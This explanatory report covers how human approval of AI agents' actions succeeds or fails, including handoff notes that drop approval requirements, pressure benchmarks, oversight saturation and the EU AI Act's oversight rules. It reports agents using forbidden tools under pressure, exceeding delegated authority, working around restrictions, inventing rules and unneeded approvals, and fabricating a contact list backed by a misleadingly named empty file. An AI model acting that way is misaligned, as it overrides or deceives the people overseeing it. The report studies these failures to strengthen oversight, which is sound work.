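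### Summaries that hide choices

Agents often work from another agent's summary instead of the full record, and a summary can mention a missing approval without making clear that work must stop. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested this with invented office tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026). One agent correctly found that an approval was missing, a second wrote a handoff note, and a third acted on the note without seeing the full rules. In their example, the team had to send a document to an outside company before a deadline. The second agent called the missing security approval a formality in its note, and the third tried to send the document.

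| How the second agent wrote the note | Missing approval no longer blocked the action | Last agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on the original finding | 0% | 0% |
| Fitted the finding around a deadline | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened the finding over several handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The researchers deliberately set up these kinds of notes, so the figures measure how much damage the notes do, not how common they are. The last agent was also instructed to treat the note as authoritative. In one comparison, 81.2% of the last agents chose a forbidden action when the note was left unrepaired. Naming the missing approval in the note lowered this only to 73.4%, but adding an explicit label that the action must stop lowered it to zero.

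Agents can also make the opposite mistake and invent a requirement. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) traced many invented restrictions to a vague line in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with a sentence that required approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request cut the share of summaries with an invented restriction from 1.8% to 0.3%. Agents also asked for unnecessary approvals less often. Such requests contribute to approval fatigue in users.

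People who approve requests face the same problem when a prompt omits earlier actions. An action may be harmless alone but complete a sequence that the rules forbid. In an experiment described in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt and 24.2% when they saw the fullest information, arranged to make the consequences clear. Their approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. When participants saw the same facts in a plain chronological log, they approved 32.5% of unsafe requests, and the difference between the log and the best display could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, however they were arranged.

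### Early commitments

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) studied teams in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. According to Reid and colleagues, he found that a flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Handing work over in a structured format instead of free text made the teams markedly more accurate.

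Reid's team also describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file whose name suggested it contained the contacts. The others took the file as proof that the list existed. They each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

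In that case people made the correction, but it still failed because the agents gave more weight to the shared file. Late approval poses a different problem. By the time a team asks permission to release its work, refusal may mean discarding twenty finished tasks that all depend on the first plan. People would plausibly then approve work they would have rejected as a plan, but the evidence from Barrak and the AI Village concerns agents' errors and does not test this. If they would, Claude Code's automatic approval of plans removes a check at the stage when refusal would waste the least work.

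### Do agents keep to the rules under pressure?

Approval rules restrain an agent only if the agent follows them or software enforces them. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) points out that when too little time remains, an agent has to choose between failing at its task and skipping a safety check. Several experiments have put agents in a similar position.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a safe tool and a forbidden one that could do the same job, with a clear warning about the harm the forbidden tool would cause. The safe tool always returned an error. The researchers then sent up to twelve increasingly urgent messages about deadlines, money or other pressures. On average, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it. Under pressure, rates ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for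 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of pressure. An agent had at most 12 turns in the test without pressure but up to 156 by the end of the full test, and a single use of the forbidden tool counted as a failure. Some agents might eventually have used it even without urgent messages. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) used performance targets instead. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a medical trial, but only 30 qualify. The agent can report the shortfall or break the rules to hide it. Across 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Newer models had a higher rate than their predecessors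 in four product families and a lower rate in five. The rules concerned honesty, law and safety, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether an agent would wait for human approval.

Ding and Zhan (2026), in *Trains but Doesn't Learn*, tested a sign-off directly. Their agents prepared AI models for customers and had to send each one to a person for approval before release. The customer's request sometimes mentioned a deadline, an important person's wishes or the money already spent. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent sent the model for approval:

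| Agent's model | No pressure | Deadline | Authority | Money already spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 87% | 20% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Deadlines had little effect, even on the older, cheaper models. Reminders of money already spent had a much larger effect, which fits the concern that early commitments weaken later approvals. The three newer models followed the rule in all 360 trials, so their true failure rate in this setting is probably below 1%.

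Newer models also do well when the user clearly refuses an action. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol handled 100 retail cases twice, once with the action approved and once with it refused. It carried out 96 of the approved actions and none of the refused ones.

Agents have more trouble when they must work out the limits of their authority themselves. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models in 6,864 runs and found that the models exceeded their authority in 19.2% of delegated tasks. Ordinary pressures caused more of this than malicious instructions did, and more reasoning did not consistently help. Asking the user before finishing could keep an agent within its authority, which is a reason to keep some questions even when they slow the work. Outside such tests, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had found cases of Claude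 taking unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Ding and Zhan concluded that the older models recognised the risk and released the work anyway. More information would therefore not have helped, and they recommend an approval step that the agent cannot bypass.

### Oversight saturation

An approval step that no agent can bypass still depends on the person reviewing the requests. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when too many agents act too fast for their human overseers to examine their actions. The problem grows with each agent added to a team. Reviewers develop automation bias and approval fatigue, and may eventually lose skill.

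Saturation is harder to see than a backlog because a reviewer who reads less keeps the queue short. Reid's team warns that this can go unnoticed for a long time before a serious mistake gets through. They base the account on established research, not a new experiment with teams of agents.

Reid and colleagues' main remedy is to limit how much one person may review and make the agents wait when requests exceed that limit. If a reviewer can properly examine 20 requests an hour and five agents each send ten in that time, the organisation would have to pause three agents, add reviewers or let automatic rules settle 30 of the requests. Companies are likely to resist pausing agents they have paid for. Reid and colleagues would reserve automatic approval for low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. They also recommend testing reviewers with planted errors and leaving some decisions entirely to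 people so that they keep their skills.

### When approval improves teamwork

Approval can also help a team use what its members know. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports on 1,482 sessions in which small teams answered questions about archaeological data. Each team had one AI agent and up to two simulated people, one instructed to act as a data analyst and the other as a researcher.

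Some teams simply shared a workspace. Others first wrote down who knew what, what evidence the answer needed, which actions required approval and who should give it. An action on that list could not take effect until its approver agreed, while other actions went ahead freely. The researchers also tested the shared record alone, and approvals alone with approvers chosen in advance. They scored the final answers from 0 to 1:

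| Simulated people on the team | Workspace only | Shared record | Approvals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analyst | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Data analyst and researcher | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

An agent working alone scored 0.71. Adding two knowledgeable colleagues without any structure lowered the score to 0.63. The shared record and approvals together raised the three-member team's score to 0.76. In one task, the team had to find the second time that house sizes and the number of daggers both fell. Without the structure, both colleagues contributed, but the agent still used an unsuitable method and put the result in its answer. When the record and approvals were in place, the colleagues had to check the choice of data and the evidence before the agent could edit the answer, which gave them a definite point at which their knowledge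 could change the result.

The gain for three-member teams is the clearest finding. The other differences, including the best team's lead over the agent working alone, are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from repairing the harm done by poor coordination. The structure also required more communication. Three-member teams sent about 18 messages per session instead of six, though they did almost the same amount of other work.

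The simulated people ran on the same language model as the agent, DeepSeek V3.2, with different instructions. They could not get bored, be away or resent an interruption, so the study provides little evidence about how real approvers would behave after many requests. The results do suggest that a team gains most from approval when its members decide beforehand which few actions need it and who knows enough to judge them.

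## Laws and designs meant to keep approval meaningful, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. A coding agent that edits a shop's website would not normally count, so most permission prompts fall outside these rules. The Act also excludes military systems. (The US Senate's draft rules for those likewise call for people who can intervene.)

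### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the oversight rule. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
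- interpret the output correctly
- override or disregard the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

These rules describe a person who can intervene, but they do not generally require anyone to approve the system's actions beforehand. The provider can build in the safeguards or leave some to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to *Judges-in-the-loop?*, deployers must assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

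The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a station's cameras against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so the deployer has to wait for the slower of the two. This is a true approval requirement, and its value depends on how independent the two checks are. Suppose each person catches 80% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of false matches get past both. If the second person catches only a fifth of what the first one missed, perhaps because both are looking at the same blurred image, 16% get past both.

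The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. It also says the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and an automatic log of the two confirmations could be enough. Such a log would not show whether either person had compared the faces.

Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person rule if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These authorities have some of the strongest reasons to act quickly on a match, and a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty.

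The duty on automation bias is also weaker than it looks. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, even though the system's design and the conditions of its use also cause it. They expect the duty to be hard to enforce. An on-screen warning might satisfy it even if the deployer gives each overseer 300 cases a day.

### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026 because delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

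| System | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
| Certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and their safety components | From 2 August 2028 |
| Any of these already on the market by its date | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems intended for public authorities | Providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |

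A company that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting Article 14, as long as it doesn't change the design much. That gives providers a reason to release early and avoid redesigns, including ones that would improve oversight. Once the duty applies, it will bind competitors too, as a market-wide trading pause makes every firm wait.

It is also unclear how regulators will check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it would pass a checklist that requires a trained person and a stop button, but would fail an experiment that included some wrong outputs.

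### Green's objection and the moral crumple zone

Ben Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks oversight rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms. The policies depended on people being able to provide that oversight, but the evidence suggested they could not. Worse, he argued, the promise of a human overseer gives a false sense of security, which lets governments adopt faulty or controversial software without addressing its problems. He told the *Financial Times* that overseers work to tight schedules and have many cases to review, according to the university's Ford School (2025).

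American governments are moving in the direction he warned about. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds the same safeguard in the White House's AI policy framework and in new state legislation.

The first half of Green's objection has strong support, at least for hurried reviewers with many cases. Anthropic's testers, for example, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The second half is harder to establish, because a survey of policies can show what their drafters assumed but not how many agencies would have rejected the software without a promise of human oversight. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. This would delay the algorithm's adoption but not each decision made with it.

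A nominal approver is also a convenient person to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even though that person had little control over what happened.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that the automatic system had correctly started. Managers had also not repaired a recurring fault in the filters. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

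In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software misclassified her, and the car's original emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that her phone had distracted her, so some of the blame was fair, but they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. People are also bad at watching a car that almost always drives itself.

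Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and lawsuits went against the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software before the accidents became widely known. An approver is in a worse position than those technicians because there is a record of the approval.

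### What a formal duty can still do

In defense of human oversight, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* that responsibility is easier to establish when a person takes part in a decision, since the operator or supervisor can often be the responsible party. Without such a person, the developer, the deployer and the user can each blame the others. But this describes Elish's crumple zone almost exactly, and making a person easy to blame is useful only if that person could have prevented the harm.

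The EU AI Act's human oversight duty can bind the people who design the overseer's job. Article 14 sets requirements for the system and its provider, and other parts of the Act set requirements for the deployer. If nobody could have overseen the system effectively, the provider may have broken the law even though an overseer clicked "approve". An overseer with a legal basis for overriding the system is also in a stronger position when a manager complains about delays. But Article 14 doesn't stop an employer from setting a quota that makes refusal impractical. To prevent that, the authority and support that deployers must give overseers would have to include enough time.

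Catching errors is also only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists others, including justifying a decision, respecting the dignity of the people it affects, taking responsibility, and adding friction to slow a process down. A benefits officer who catches no more errors than the software can still listen to a claimant and explain the refusal. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers should regulate the whole arrangement of person and machine, instead of carelessly inserting a person into it. Lawmakers would first have to say what the person is there to do, because a design that suits one purpose may not suit another.

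These duties also assume that some organisation controls the system. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents from several organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent might each have a diligent overseer, but neither overseer could see the whole exchange.

### Fewer and larger requests

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to support human overseers in their paper on AI agents. They cite research behind many of these and recommend combining several, but they tested none. The main designs differ in how long they make a team wait and how good the evidence for them is.

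One design reserves approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions. Mitchell and colleagues call the limits on what an agent may do alone "bounded autonomy", and the checkpoint before a consequential step "action gating". At a checkpoint, the agent can offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. Other actions go ahead at once, which reduces total delay, but the important ones still wait. The evidence for this design is mostly indirect. Studies show that people handle many routine requests badly, but few have tested whether they do better when they see only the important ones. The design also depends on someone recognising in advance which actions are dangerous.

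A team can also ask for approval of a plan or a finished batch instead of each action. Ten separate requests that each wait five minutes hold up the work for 50 minutes, while a single longer review might take 15. The reviewer can also see how the steps fit together. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single actions, which is the main evidence for this approach, though it is only suggestive.

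An agent may depart from a plan after someone has approved it. Reviewing a batch of completed actions shows what the agent did, but this is safe only for actions the team can undo, because the review comes after the work. Rejecting a batch may also mean redoing all of it.

### Keeping the reviewer's own judgment

Approvers who read the machine's recommendation first tend to judge everything else in light of it. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "pre-commitment" for having approvers record their own view before they see the recommendation. Auditors can also use that record later.

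Requests can wait much longer when reviewers form an independent view. If a reviewer can handle ten requests an hour and receives four, the average wait is ten minutes by the queueing formula given earlier. If forming an independent view doubles the time for each review, the average wait rises to an hour.

Some of the best direct evidence for this design comes from a 2021 experiment with 199 people. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared designs that simply explained the AI's suggestion with designs that made people think for themselves, including one in which they decided before seeing the suggestion. People relied less on wrong suggestions when the design made them think. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chose software by user satisfaction would probably remove those designs. The participants did short tasks, so the experiment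 doesn't show whether the benefit lasts through months of approvals.

Planting known errors among real requests measures whether a reviewer is paying attention, provided the errors look real. It adds little delay, since two planted requests among 40 a day take up 5% of the reviewer's day. But the results come slowly. After 20 working days the reviewer has seen 40 planted errors, and if they caught half, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

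Planted errors may also improve attention. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Airport scanners show their operators fictitious weapons partly for this reason. The effect is less certain for people reading commands or contracts.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may focus on scoring well on whatever is measured. A reviewer scored only on how many planted errors they catch could reject anything doubtful, which would delay the team.

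Rotating reviewers helps limit fatigue. European rules normally limit airport security staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, which fits the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited. But handovers take time. If a new reviewer needs ten minutes to catch up every two hours, the team loses about 8% of its review time, and it also needs a larger pool of qualified people. Rotation does little for reviewers who are inattentive from the start, as most of Anthropic's testers were. Mitchell's team also proposes moving people between work with and without AI so that they keep their skills, which is plausible but would take years to test properly.

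Finally, an organisation can separate approvers from the people who benefit from speed. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, warns that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and argues for institutions that do not assume overseers will judge well.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the idea. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that when researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors' reports became more truthful and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so separating the auditors from the factories may not explain all of the improvement.

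An independent approver usually knows less about the work, and explaining it to them takes time. Review by a close colleague, which DORA recommends for software, is a compromise, but that colleague may be under the same deadline.

### Sorting 200 requests a day

Suppose a team of agents sends 200 requests a day to a reviewer who can properly examine only 40, at 12 minutes each over an eight-hour day. The reviewer could skim all 200 in 2.4 minutes each. Alternatively, a rule could send the reviewer only the 40 requests that look irreversible and let the other 160 go ahead.

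Suppose that four requests a day would do serious and permanent harm, that a proper review catches 90% of these, and that skimming catches 15%, close to the rate among Anthropic's testers. If the rule wrongly classes a share *m* of the dangerous requests as reversible, reviewers who use the rule catch 0.9 × (1 − *m*) of all dangerous requests.

| Method | Dangerous requests caught per day | Dangerous requests let through per day |
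|---|---|---|
| Skim all 200 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Sort, *m* = 0% | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Sort, *m* = 10% | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Sort, *m* = 30% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Sort, *m* = 50% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Sort, *m* = 83% | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Sort, *m* = 95% | 0.2 | 3.8 |

With these numbers, sorting is better than skimming unless the rule misclassifies more than 83% of dangerous requests. Skimming is so ineffective that choosing 40 requests at random would catch slightly more than skimming all 200. If skimming caught half of the dangerous requests, sorting would be worse once *m* passed 44%.

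A rule can do worse than chance if it misclassifies irreversible actions as reversible. For example, making a private folder public can be irreversible even though anyone can change the setting back, because strangers may have copied the files in the meantime. If most of a team's dangerous requests are of this kind, the rule will let them through every time without human review. An agent could also split an irreversible job into steps that each look harmless.

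A more cautious rule does not necessarily help. Suppose a broader rule lowers *m* from 30% to 5% but sends the reviewer 80 requests. The reviewer now has time to examine 30 properly and skim the other 50. If the dangerous requests are spread evenly among the 80, the reviewer catches about 41% of all dangerous requests, compared with 63% under the narrower rule. The team would need a second reviewer to benefit from the extra caution.

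Sorting also lets 160 requests go ahead without waiting. But 40 proper reviews fill the reviewer's whole day, so the queue would keep growing. To stay below the 70% mark from the drone studies, the reviewer could take no more than 28 requests a day.

A machine reviewer could check the 160 requests that no person sees. If it blocked 89% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's did in the tester study, the number let through at *m* = 30% would fall from about 1.5 a day to 0.4. The gain would be smaller if the machine reviewer and the sorting rule tended to miss the same kinds of action.

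The team can estimate *m* by running known dangerous actions through the rule without carrying them out. If the rule sorts all 60 of 60 such actions correctly, *m* is probably below 5% for actions of those kinds. The team would have to repeat the test whenever the agents get new tools, and could send any unfamiliar action to the reviewer until it has done so.
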